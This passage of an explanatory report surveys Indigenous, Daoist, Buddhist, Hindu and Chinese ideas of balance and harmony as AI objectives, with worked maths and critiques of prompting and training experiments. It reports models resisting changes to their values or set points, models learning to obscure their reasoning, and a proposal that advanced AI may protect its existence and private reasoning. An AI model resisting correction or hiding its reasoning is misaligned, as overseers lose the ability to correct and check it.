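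Kite and her relatives Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis develop this into a procedure for building a computer in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). The procedure follows the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge. People who cut the sixteen willows for the frame offer tobacco in exchange, and after using the lodge they can reuse it, burn it or return it to the earth. A computer's builders would begin by studying and by consulting a committee of people who know about computing, ethics and mining. They would then ask why the machine is needed and identify everyone it affects, including the communities where the raw materials come from. They would pay fair wages, repair the land, and design the machine so that people can mend it and reuse its parts.

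Stover adds a limit on how much to take. His family doesn't want to take anything that the earth can't replace in a reasonable time, and would look elsewhere rather than wipe out a whole stand of willows. This is probably the easiest of these ideas to turn into a test, because a forester can compare the rate of cutting with the rate of regrowth.

In a five-day hackathon, an all-Indigenous team from the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group made a prototype of Hua Kiʻi, an app that recognises objects and gives their Hawaiian names. Reciprocity influenced what the team chose to make and led it to involve Hawaiian language keepers from the start. The team still had to rely on existing software modules, which were built on non-Indigenous assumptions about how language is used. The working group says its workshops later led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences.

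Other peoples have related ideas. Māori *utu* is the duty to answer a gift or an injury so that a relationship returns to balance. Quechua and Aymara communities in the Andes practise *ayni*, in which a household that receives help with its harvest owes similar help later. *Buen vivir*, or living well, is the idea that a good life with others and with nature matters more than growth. It has Andean roots, and Ecuador wrote it into its 2008 constitution.

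None of the AI proposals described here contains a worked-out objective based on circulation. Lewis and colleagues say that turning their concepts into software specifications "will be a long process". The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group likewise leaves open how to translate cultural values into code.

### An objective that a system can satisfy

Balance is easier to write down. A set-point objective gives each quantity a target and penalises the system for missing it in either direction. Suppose a system has 8 units of effort, and each unit produces either 3 of good A or 1 of good B. If $x$ units go to A, then $A = 3x$ and $B = 8 - x$. The total is

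$$A + B = 8 + 2x$$

This keeps rising with $x$, so a system that maximises the total puts everything into A and produces 24 of A and none of B. Now suppose the system has a target of 6 for each good and minimises

$$(A-6)^2 + (B-6)^2 = (3x-6)^2 + (2-x)^2 = 10(x-2)^2$$

The penalty falls to zero at $x = 2$. The system spends 2 units on A and 6 on B, gets 6 of each, and stops.

Economists avoid extremes in another way, by assuming diminishing returns, where each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. For example, a system that maximises $\ln A + \ln B$ divides its effort equally between goods A and B.

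| Objective | With 8 units of effort | With 16 units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise A + B | 24 of A, 0 of B | 48 of A, 0 of B |
| Maximise ln A + ln B | 12 of A, 4 of B | 24 of A, 8 of B |
| Minimise distance from 6 and 6 | 6 of A, 6 of B | 6 of A, 6 of B, 8 units unused |

Only the set-point objective lets the system stop before it has used all the effort available. This objective still has a maximum, since minimising a penalty is the same as maximising its negative, but the system can reach that maximum, and going further would not improve its score.

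Squaring the misses makes the system spread them out, because one miss of 4 adds 16 to the total, while two misses of 2 add only 8. But the result can still be lopsided when effort is scarce. With only 4 units of effort, the best the system can do is 4.8 of A and 2.4 of B, because B takes more effort to make.

In practice the system may not stop at the target either. If it can't be sure how much A it has, its expected penalty for A is

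$$\mathbb{E}[(A-6)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-6)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A)$$

Hitting the target on average removes the first term. The second term is the remaining uncertainty, which the system could keep reducing by recounting its stock or building a stronger warehouse. A designer can limit this by penalizing effort or by accepting any value within a range. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which models machines on the body's sense of its own condition, gives internal quantities such as energy and heat a preferred range with soft edges. This is meant to prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal instability.

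The underlying mathematics comes from the study of animals. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) traces it to the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 account of drive, the gap between an animal's present state and a stable one. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives the version used in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards:

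$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance from the set point at time $t$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the reward. If $\beta = 1$ and an agent has a food level of 2 and a set point of 6, eating 3 units brings the level to 5, cuts the distance from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3. Eating 3 more brings the level to 8, raises the distance to 2 and gives a reward of −1. The agent gains nothing by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding, because it loses as much reward while its food level falls as it gets from eating back to where it started.

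A fixed set point captures only part of Daoist balance. A thermostat counteracts every change in temperature, whereas Song describes a tradition in which change is normal and people adjust their lives to the seasons. A thermostat designed on Daoist lines would let the house be cooler in winter, and the people living there would dress more warmly.

### A sketch of circulation as a score

Circulation could have a formula too. The following one is only an illustration, and none of the writers above proposes it. Suppose an AI system runs a plant that washes wool. Each week the plant takes $T$ units of water from a river and returns $R$ units of clean water. An objective that rewarded a growing stock would maximise $T - R$, the water the plant keeps. An objective that rewarded return might minimise $(T-R)^2$, but a plant that took nothing and washed nothing would score perfectly, and so would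 one that pumped huge volumes round in a circle. The formula also needs a target for the flow, $F$, which is the water the plant needs for its work:

$$L = (T-F)^2 + (T-R)^2$$

A lower $L$ is better. If the plant needs 10 units a week, four ways of running it compare as follows.

| Plan | Taken | Returned | Kept | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the water | 10 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Use it and return it | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
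| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pump it round | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,600 |

The score correctly picks the second plan, but it would work less well where goods pass around a ring of households. Suppose one household gives 5 baskets of food to a second, the second gives 5 to a third, and the third gives 5 to the first. No household repays the one that gave to it, yet each gives as much as it receives. A score for this kind of circulation would have to compare each household's total giving with its total receiving.

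Kite's offerings fit the formula poorly. Nobody expects the tobacco to be worth as much as the willows, and she says such exchanges signify an ongoing relationship. A mining company that paid the market price for its ore and then left would have given as much as it took, but leaving would end the relationship that Kite wants to keep.

### Agents that had to know when to stop

Researchers have tested set-point objectives in simple AI agents. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a series of small grid worlds where an agent can look for food in a 5-by-5 area. In one, more food is always better. In another, the agent loses points if it eats too little or too much. Biologists call keeping such levels stable homeostasis.

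Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms, each with three network designs, over 100 trials. In each trial an agent practised for about a million steps and then faced new layouts. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random, a rule written by hand, and the language model GPT-4o mini, which had one trial per test. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Random | Trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rule |
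|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Let food grow back | 9.04 | 0.20 to 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Share one source of food | −87.45 | −90.08 to −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

Writing balance into a test doesn't ensure that an agent will learn it. The best trained agents matched the handwritten rule when more was better, but hardly beat random movement when they had to stay within a range. The task was possible, since the handwritten rule could do it. Unfamiliar layouts don't explain much of the failure, because the best trained agent still scored −72.91 when the layout never changed.

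The random agent won the regrowth test because it found the food so slowly that the food had time to spread across the map. Moving at random is not *wu wei*, although a Daoist might like the result.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and gave language models only the numbers. At each of 100 steps, Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini received its current levels and reward, then chose how much to consume. Random changes kept pushing the levels off target. Each model ran each test ten times. Both could usually hold one level near its target. With two levels to manage, they often did well at first but then consumed far too much of one, even though the levels were independent and overshooting lowered the reward.

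In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second good, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 in a single step. By then it was 10,984 units over the target. In a different test, a model had to split 10 units a step between two goods with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial with a sensible mixture, but by the eleventh step it was putting all 10 units into the first good, and it finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. An explicit hint to balance the two goods helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

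In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a plainer account of the same tests, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta suggest several causes. Developers may have trained the models on simple weighted sums of scores, where a model can often score well enough by pursuing one objective and neglecting the rest, as in the example with 24 of A and none of B. Or the models may have been copying their own recent answers. Copying seems more likely to explain the runaway consumption, because steps of exactly five look like a model continuing a number pattern. Some trials went well to the end, so the models could do the task at least some of the time.

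Both language models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these results are weak evidence of what current agents would do. The tests also come from biology and economics, not from Daoist or Indigenous thought. They measure whether a machine can hold a target that somebody has given it, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the target was a good one.

### Who chooses the set points?

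In the river example, a system with set points of 6 and 6 picks plan R, which gives the two farms exactly those scores. With set points of 9 and 4 it picks Q, and with set points of 7 and −3 it picks N, the plan that ruins the neighbour. Whoever chooses the set points can make the system pick any plan, and can call the result balance.

If a designer uses today's values, 4 and 4, as the set points, the system does best by rejecting all four plans. It rejects even R, which would help both farms equally, because R would add 8 penalty points. The harm is greater where people start out unequal. If one farm has 10 and the other has 1, and the set points are fixed at those levels, the system would treat any improvement in the poorer farm's position as an error to correct.

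*Wu wei* carries a similar risk, because leaving things alone benefits whoever is already ahead. But Daoists haven't always used it to preserve the existing order. *Alternative AI Philosophy* describes women who rejected the roles that Confucian society prescribed by entering Daoist temples, where some led congregations. They saw the social order itself as artificial. A set-point formula can't determine whether the present arrangement is natural or forced, so a person has to decide that before choosing the numbers.

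Reciprocity offers some protection because it takes into account what people took in the past. But the result depends on when the counting starts. If a company took 100 units from a community last year and now returns everything it takes, a ledger that starts today shows perfect circulation and leaves out the old debt. *Making Kin with the Machines* comes from writers whose peoples lost land to colonisation, and who would have good reason to object to that starting date.

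The working group thinks the community concerned should choose. Its guidelines call for AI designed in partnership with particular Indigenous communities and accountable to them first, and for those communities to control their own data. This is better than leaving the numbers to a distant company, but community control doesn't settle disagreements within a community, such as the one at Pechawis's dinner table, or protect outsiders. In a short story in the position paper, the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf imagines an independent Hawaiʻi that requires every visitor to use an AI guide, penalises most public use of languages other than Hawaiian, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour.

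People also need to be able to change the set points later. A system penalised for straying from 6 has a reason to resist anyone who wants to move the target to 12, because under its current objective the new level would be a deviation of 6, with a penalty of 36 points. Pihlakas plans to test this problem in a setting where some agents can change their subordinates' objectives and the subordinates can help or obstruct the change.

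## Have these values been built into language models, and did behaviour change?

For more than two thousand years, Buddhist teachers have warned people against holding their goals too tightly, as an AI system does when it resists every change to its set points. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) try to turn that warning and three related teachings into a way of building AI, called Contemplative AI. They put the teachings into prompts for two OpenAI language models, and the models' behaviour changed. Another project trained a medical assistant on Hindu principles, and its behaviour changed too. It is harder to tell whether the Buddhist or Hindu ideas caused the changes, or whether any sensible request to be careful and kind would have had the same effect.

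### Four Buddhist principles

Laukkonen and colleagues expect rules and human oversight to fail once AI systems become much more intelligent than the people controlling them. They want good conduct to come from the system's own picture of the world instead, so they chose principles that, in their view, describe reality rather than prescribe particular acts.

Mindfulness is continuous awareness of what one's own mind is doing. In a machine, one process would do the work while another monitored it for biases and subgoals nobody asked for, and corrected them early.

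Emptiness (*śūnyatā*) is the teaching that nothing has a fixed essence of its own, including goals, beliefs and the self. A system that applied it would treat every goal as provisional. Laukkonen and colleagues express this in the mathematics of active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which brains constantly predict what they will sense and act to reduce their errors. The system chooses its beliefs, $q(s)$, to minimise

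$$F = \int q(s) \log \left( \frac{q(s)}{p(o \mid s)\, p(s)^{\alpha}} \right) ds$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability the system gave state $s$ before its new observation $o$, $p(o \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in that state, and $\alpha$ sets how much the earlier probability counts. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the system revise its estimates faster.

Suppose a hospital assistant is 90% sure that a patient wants comfort and 10% sure that she wants the full truth. She then asks a question that patients who want the truth are four times as likely to ask. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds in favour of comfort fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, a 69% probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the earlier odds count as 3 to 1, so they fall to 3 to 4, a 43% probability, and the assistant switches to telling her the full truth.

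The same setting also weakens good commitments. An assistant that was 90% sure it shouldn't help a man find his ex-wife's new address would give way just as quickly if he offered a plausible excuse. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on another of their principles, boundless care, to keep a flexible system from drifting into harm. But they also want the system to treat every clause of any written charter as provisional, which would include the commitment to care.

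Non-duality is the idea that self and other are not fundamentally separate. A system with this insight would still distinguish its own outputs from a user's for practical purposes, but it wouldn't rank its own interests above anyone else's. Laukkonen and colleagues say the insight "logically equates" the suffering of others with one's own, but this would make a system kinder only if it already minded its own suffering. The researchers accept that emptiness and non-duality might not produce benevolence by themselves, so they add boundless care.

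Boundless care is equal compassion (*karuṇā*) for all beings. A machine built with it would treat other people's distress as an error in its own functioning and try to reduce it.

In the river example, seeing no line between self and other doesn't determine how a system should divide the water. A non-dual pump controller might count the neighbour's gains the same as its owner's. It would then choose plan Q, which has the largest total, as a utilitarian would, and leave the neighbour at 4. A controller guided by boundless care could choose plan R if its designer measured suffering as, say, the distance below a score of 6, because Q leaves the neighbour 2 short and R leaves nobody short.

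### Architecture, charter or reward

*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* describes three routes, the most ambitious of which is a new architecture that builds the principles into the equations by which the system perceives and acts. It would use active inference, which Laukkonen and colleagues concede isn't ready to replace today's language models. In the meantime, they suggest smaller additions, such as having a model reason about everyone its action would affect before it uses a tool. Developers could also adjust a model's training so that its internal activity is similar when it processes "self" and "other", a method that an earlier experiment linked to less deception.

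A written charter would be easier. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, then learns from the revisions. A contemplative charter could include the clause that there is no fundamental separation between the agent and others. A second program would check each answer and block those that broke the charter. People could read and amend the charter, though a model might follow its wording without fulfilling its purpose.

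Developers could also reward individual steps in a model's written reasoning, such as noticing a rigid assumption or treating helping others as helping oneself. The proposal would also "penalize purely self-centric or zero-sum reasoning steps", which makes it the most direct plan so far for training a language model out of win-lose reasoning.

Zero-sum reasoning is sometimes correct. If two patients need the only free intensive-care bed, one will go without, and a model reasoning honestly would write that down. A model that loses reward for doing so may learn to understate the conflict. It may also stop writing competitive thoughts while continuing to act on them, and Laukkonen and colleagues mention that models could learn to obscure their reasoning. It would be safer to base the reward on what happens to the other party, and to penalise a model only for treating a shared gain as a contest.

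Their own experiments used none of these routes. They simply added the principles to the prompt.

### One hundred harmful requests

AILuminate is a collection of requests that a safe model should handle with care, on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and defamation. Laukkonen and colleagues gave 100 of them to GPT-4o seven times each, once unmodified and once with each of six contemplative prompts. Four of the prompts covered one principle each, a longer one combined all four, and the sixth, "prior relaxation", had the model reflect on its biases and on possible harms in a separate step before it answered. GPT-4o then graded every answer from 0 to 100.

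| Prompt | Mean safety score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain was statistically significant except the one for emptiness (p = 0.19). With the combined prompt, the average score rose by almost one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.96). Psychologists usually call an effect size above 0.8 large.

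But the "safety score" measured much more than safety. Harmfulness counted for 20% of it, clear refusals for 15%, avoiding bias for 15% and admitting uncertainty for 10%. The other 40% went to wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, so the grader gave marks for the compassion that the prompts asked for. If GPT-4o applied the weights exactly, a rise of 38 points on those three criteria would account for the whole 15.3-point gain without any answer becoming less harmful.

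The published examples suggest that some of this happened. When a student who hadn't studied asked for help with cheating, the unmodified model replied that it couldn't assist. With the boundless care prompt, it also declined, but it sympathised and suggested talking to the teacher and revising the most important material. When a man asked for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend leaving him, both versions refused. The unmodified model gave some help only when asked for the easiest way to impugn someone's character, and the contemplative one gave none. The warmer refusals are better answers, particularly for a panicking student, but they don't make the model safer.

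Co-author Adam Elwood published the code under his username, aelwood, in *Contemplative Alignment Benchmark with AILuminate*. He lists only four scoring criteria there, with 35% of the score for harmfulness and none for wisdom or empathy. Scores on that narrower scale would show how much of the improvement concerns safety. A different grader would also help, because GPT-4o marked only its own answers. If it overrates solemn, compassionate prose, the contemplative prompts would get inflated scores.

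### Cooperating with a cheat

The other experiment measured choices instead of answers. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 50 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma in each condition. One opponent always cooperated, one sometimes cooperated and one never did. Laukkonen and colleagues recorded how often the model cooperated and the two players' combined score.

With an unmodified prompt, the model cooperated fully only with the opponent that always cooperated. Most of the contemplative prompts made it much more cooperative towards the other two, even the one that betrayed it in every round. The boundless care and non-duality prompts had the strongest effects, while the emptiness and mindfulness prompts made it more cautious. Most of the prompts also raised the combined score.

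Shimo, a developer who later repeated the experiment, quotes an effect size (d) above 7 for the original in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*. That is far larger than is usual in psychology, but d depends on how much the games vary as well as on how far behaviour moves. If cooperation rose from 20% to 90%, d would be 7 if single games typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, but only 2 if they differed by 35. A language model that repeats nearly the same game 50 times will easily produce a very large d.

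The combined score adds little evidence. The opponents cooperated with fixed probabilities, so nothing the model did could make them cooperate more. In Shimo's version of the game, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating therefore raises the pair's total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a betrayer. This means the combined score rises whenever the model cooperates more, even though all of the gain goes to the opponent when the opponent betrays.

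Shimo put the same four principles into the instructions of three models. Each model played 20 rounds against six opponents, once with the principles and once without.

| Before → after the contemplative prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 9B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with all opponents | 52.5% → 99.2% | 61.7% → 70.0% | 75.0% → 87.5% |
| Cooperation with a constant betrayer | 5% → 95% | 10% → 20% | 10% → 25% |
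| Model's score against the betrayer | 19 → 1 | 18 → 16 | 18 → 15 |
| Betrayer's score | 24 → 96 | 28 → 36 | 28 → 40 |
| Cohen's d, all opponents | 1.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Qwen 2.5 lost to the betrayer by 1 to 96, yet the pair's combined score rose from 43 to 97, so the game was a success by that measure. Laukkonen and colleagues believe that their prompts made GPT-4.1 nano more prosocial "without inducing naive behavior", but Qwen's behaviour looks naive. Their paper uses a Buddhist term for this, "dumb compassion". An agent that bought hospital supplies this way would soon attract dishonest suppliers.

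Generosity did improve the score against one of the six opponents, which betrayed in the first round and then copied the model's previous move. Without the prompt, Qwen 2.5 cooperated with it in only 5% of rounds. With the prompt, it cooperated in all 20, which scores 57 points, compared with 20 for betraying throughout. The best policy across both opponents is to forgive a betrayal or two and then stop forgiving. Opponents that never respond, like the three in the original experiment, can't be used to test whether a model has learned this.

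Shimo suspects that ethical instructions have less effect on smarter models, since the effect was largest on the oldest and smallest Qwen. One run per condition is too few to establish this. The three models also differ in many ways besides intelligence, and those that already cooperated more had less room to improve.

### What a fair comparison would need

All these experiments compare a contemplative prompt with no added prompt. The combined prompt instructs GPT-4o, in ordinary English, to be honest about uncertainty, careful about harm and compassionate to everyone affected. Most of these instructions are not distinctively Buddhist. To attribute any improvement to the Buddhist content, researchers would have to show that the prompt works better than a secular prompt of the same length that calls for the same conduct.

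The prior relaxation prompt comes closest to such a control. In its reflection step, the model answers questions about biases, possible harms, ethical considerations and the limits of its knowledge, with no Buddhist vocabulary. The answering step then adds a reminder that beliefs lack any "ultimate essence". This prompt produced about 60% of the combined prompt's gain and nearly twice the emptiness prompt's, which is tentative evidence that the questions helped more than the doctrine did.

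But reflection alone probably doesn't explain the results in the prisoner's dilemma. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a one-off public goods game, in which each of four players can contribute to a fund that benefits everybody. When the model answered immediately, it cooperated in 96 of 100 trials. Asking it to reason step by step made it much less cooperative, and asking it to reconsider its first decision cut cooperation by 57.7%. The game and the model were different, but the result suggests that extra thinking doesn't automatically produce generosity, so the content of the contemplative prompts probably mattered.

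The non-duality prompt includes the claim that self and other are not separate, but also an instruction to avoid "adversarial behaviors driven by self-centered priorities". A model that cooperates after reading this may just be following that instruction. Researchers could easily check by testing the metaphysics and the instruction separately.

Evidence from newer models so far mostly concerns their stated beliefs. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) tested a range of models with a 171-word version of the combined prompt. The models then described the world as safer and more alive, with medium effects (0.58 and 0.63 on a scale similar to Cohen's d), which brought them closer to the average human. More than half of their positions on a worldview survey also changed. They agreed more that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that events are determined, and less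 that people are innately inclined to evil or that achievement is the purpose of life.

This shows that a short prompt can shift a model's professed worldview, including in ways a developer might not intend. A company that wanted a more cooperative assistant might get one that also leans towards determinism, which could change its answer to a woman who asks whether her brother could have stopped drinking. Laukkonen and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were smuggling religion into AI. They reply that therapists have already made mindfulness secular, and that developers should let outsiders inspect their work. This reply is reasonable for mindfulness, but much less so for claims about the nature of reality.

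Tests of behaviour on current models are only beginning. In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) describe software they are building to compare models on mental-health tasks, but the part that would add contemplative prompts is still under development. They warn that new models can make earlier findings obsolete almost at once. This warning applies to findings on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano.

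Scammell's *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a 2025 symposium in London where about 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners discussed the project. Some of the teachers were curious but sceptical about turning emptiness into defined terms and algorithms. The participants also discussed how to measure wisdom in a machine. One suggestion was to ask a model the same question repeatedly and check whether its replies become angry. This would be a more demanding test than grading single answers, because a single wise-sounding paragraph is easy to fake.

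### Ahimsa and dharma as rewards

A prompt lasts only as long as somebody keeps including it, and a user may be able to argue the model out of it, whereas training changes the model itself. In *Contemplative Constitutional AI*, Elwood, again writing under his username, aelwood, describes a way to train a model on the Buddhist principles. An open model such as Qwen answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one principle and rewrites it. Training then teaches the model to prefer the new version to the old. With 1,290 requests and four principles, the method yields 5,160 pairs of answers. Elwood plans to compare the trained models with the originals on safety and general ability, but has reported no results. The comparison would also need a control, such as a model trained the same way on a charter of ordinary good manners.

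Kapil Madan's *ArGen* goes further, with a trained system and a result. Madan built a medical information assistant, MedGuide-AI, on principles from Hindu texts such as the *Bhagavad Gita*. *Ahimsa* (non-harm) became a requirement to give safe answers, and *dharma* (duty) a requirement to stay within the assistant's field. A third requirement, helpfulness, covered clarity, completeness, relevance and empathy.

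In training, the assistant writes several answers to the same question. Another language model grades each answer on each principle. Rules in ordinary program code also check the answers, with one function for *ahimsa* and another for *dharma*, and feed the results into the reward. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, then compares each answer's reward, $r_i$, with the rewards of the rest of the group:

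$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. Suppose a patient asks whether she should sell her shares to pay for an operation, and four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The best explains the operation and suggests a financial adviser, while the worst tells her which shares to sell. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so $A_i$ is about 1.6 for the best answer and −1.2 for the worst. Over many such questions, the assistant learns not to give investment advice.

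Madan reports that the assistant scored 70.9% higher than the baseline on keeping to its field. This is a relative improvement, as a rise from 0.50 to about 0.85 would be. The result shows that a developer can take a principle from a Hindu text, write it as a reward and get a measurable change. Auditors can also read the rules in the code, unlike values that exist only in a network's weights.

However, the assistant was trained to stay on topic, and a bank could use the same reward to keep its chatbot to mortgages. The training would have been identical if Madan had named the two functions "safety" and "scope", so the gain can't be evidence for Hindu ethics in particular. Madan doesn't claim that it is, and presents the assistant as a demonstration that developers can build in whatever values they choose.

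The code also leaves out much of *dharma*. *ArGen* itself mentions *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties specific to a context. Suppose a woman asks the assistant how to treat bruises and adds that her husband caused them. A scope check might count advice about shelters and the police as off topic, while a doctor who took duty seriously would give it. The principles can also conflict. In the *Gita*, the warrior Arjuna can't bear to fight his own relatives, and the god Krishna urges him to do his duty and fight. Whoever sets the weights in a reward formula chooses how much non-harm counts against duty, a question Hindu commentators have debated for centuries.

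### Whether trained values last

A value instilled by training may not survive later training or apply in new situations. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on compassion for animals, which resembles boundless care.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained some models on documents about compassion for animals and others on documents about urban density. The urban density models served as a control, which the Buddhist experiments lack. The original Llama model scored only 10.3 on the test questions, and any sort of training greatly improved its ability to answer them. Without the control, that improvement would have been attributed to the material about compassion. The models trained on animal compassion also showed more compassion for humans than the urban density models did, so the value spread beyond animals.

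A less encouraging result comes from *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), which began with a model that had already learned compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on 30 test questions. One copy was then trained to write code and another to be a helpful general assistant. The coding copy scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change, but the helpful copy fell to 35.7%. Nearly every chatbot is trained to be helpful, so a developer who wants a compassionate one would have to test for compassion again at the end, or teach it last.

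Both experiments scored the models' answers to questions, so they don't show whether compassion would carry over into how a model acts. A model that learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma might still bargain ruthlessly when a client asked it to negotiate a lease, so developers would have to test it on that task directly.

Values that do last create a different problem, because models can resist changing them. The models in *Alignment midtraining for animals* became more suspicious of deals that would modify their values, and were reluctant to trade compassion for greater ability or ability for greater compassion. This resistance is welcome if the values are good, but dangerous if training has instilled the wrong ones. It is also close to the opposite of emptiness, since the models became more attached to their values as they became more compassionate.

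## What happened when governments wrote harmony into AI principles?

Putting harmony on a list of AI principles changes nothing until somebody turns the word into a duty. The best-known texts from China and from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, rarely did that. Most of the duties they list beside harmony would have followed from safety, fairness or human rights anyway. The clearest exceptions are a Chinese researcher's proposals for how people should treat future machines and a clause in UNESCO's text about turning people against each other.

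### Two Chinese lists from 2019

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter, later criticised governments for treating AI as a zero-sum game. Tsinghua University, Peking University, national research institutes and an industry alliance endorsed the principles the same day. "Harmony and Cooperation" is the twelfth of the fifteen principles. It calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governance and cope with AI's effects together.

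About three weeks later, on 17 June, a national expert committee published eight governance principles and put "harmony and friendliness" first. Under this principle, as rendered in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), developers should work for the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values, promote "human-machine harmony", safeguard "societal security", respect human rights and prevent misuse. The English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) calls it "Harmony and Human-friendly", which suggests fitting machines to people more than mutual adjustment.

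So harmony in the Beijing list is mainly between countries and organisations, while in the national list it is between people and machines. Zeng, who also sat on the national committee, gave it another meaning. In *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN, he said that many companies were developing human-centric AI, but that China wanted to promote "the harmony between the human and ecology". The committee's first principle doesn't mention ecology, although its third calls for green development.

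Some secondary accounts mix up the two lists. You On AI's *The Beijing AI Principles* gives the correct date and publisher for the Beijing list but presents the national committee's eight principles as its contents, and treats their order as significant. A reader who relied on that page would wrongly think the Beijing drafters had put harmony first.

### Crossing out the word

Deleting harmony from the national list would remove only one duty, to "promote human-machine harmony". The first principle would still include well-being, human rights and the ban on abuse, the second would include equal opportunity, and the fifth would include explainable, auditable systems. The committee didn't define human-machine harmony or say how to test for it. Engineers at a hospital that used AI for diagnosis could show inspectors a record of dangerous mistakes as evidence of safety, and separate error rates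 for men and women as evidence of fairness, but they wouldn't know what to show for harmony.

In an essay on AI in Chinese public services for the innovation foundation Nesta, Danit Gal found that most of the ethical issues, and the government's ways of handling them, were not unique to China. The exception was the concept of harmony. This fits the result of the deletion, in which harmony was a distinctive word among familiar duties.

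*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European Union (EU) guidelines, finds a larger difference. It says the EU's principles mostly forbid things and protect individuals against the state, while the Chinese ones set out a direction for AI and protect people against commercial exploitation. This contrast is partly right but overstated, because the national committee also prohibited abuse and wanted people to be able to withdraw permission to use their data.

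Harmony then became less prominent. In 2021 the committee issued a longer set of ethical norms, which *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) examines along with other official documents. The norms' six basic requirements are human welfare, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical cultivation. Harmony appears only among the general aims and in a clause about "human–computer harmony and friendliness" under human welfare. The position paper that China's foreign ministry addressed to all countries in 2022 emphasised "people-centered" AI and "AI for good".

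Di Toro still considers the clause one of the most original passages in these documents. She also finds Confucian thought in the norms' call for "self-reflection and self-discipline" at every stage of an AI system's life. A list of forbidden outputs would not require this of developers, but a regulator could hardly check whether they had done it except by asking them.

### What people might owe machines

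Zeng has done the most to explain what human-machine harmony means. He proposed a set of Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles in 2018. In slides from November 2020, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, he traced harmony to Confucius and extended it from the self, the family and government to relations between countries, and finally to relations between humans and AI. He also calls harmony "optimizing symbiosis", a phrase that appears in the Beijing list.

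Three years later, in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) proposed 22 principles for a society shared with AGI and superintelligence, which they expect to be alive. Eleven apply to the machines, six to humans and five to both. Many are familiar, such as safety, privacy and the avoidance of bias, but the human duties go much further than the official lists. Under these principles, people should respect the privacy of advanced AI and should not threaten its survival as a group for humanity's benefit, unless coexistence puts human existence at extreme risk. AI should help write the laws of the shared society, and may protect its existence if it doesn't endanger others and no court has ruled against it. Zeng, Lu and Sun also extend the Golden Rule to how people treat machines.

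These duties don't follow from safety or fairness as people usually understand them, and some of them make safety harder. A laboratory might want to read an advanced model's private reasoning to find out whether it plans to deceive anyone. The three authors would protect an AI's privacy only if the AI poses no actual challenge to human safety, but the laboratory may not know whether it does until it has read the reasoning. They would also require the AI to explain itself where its privacy affects people, but a deceptive AI could lie.

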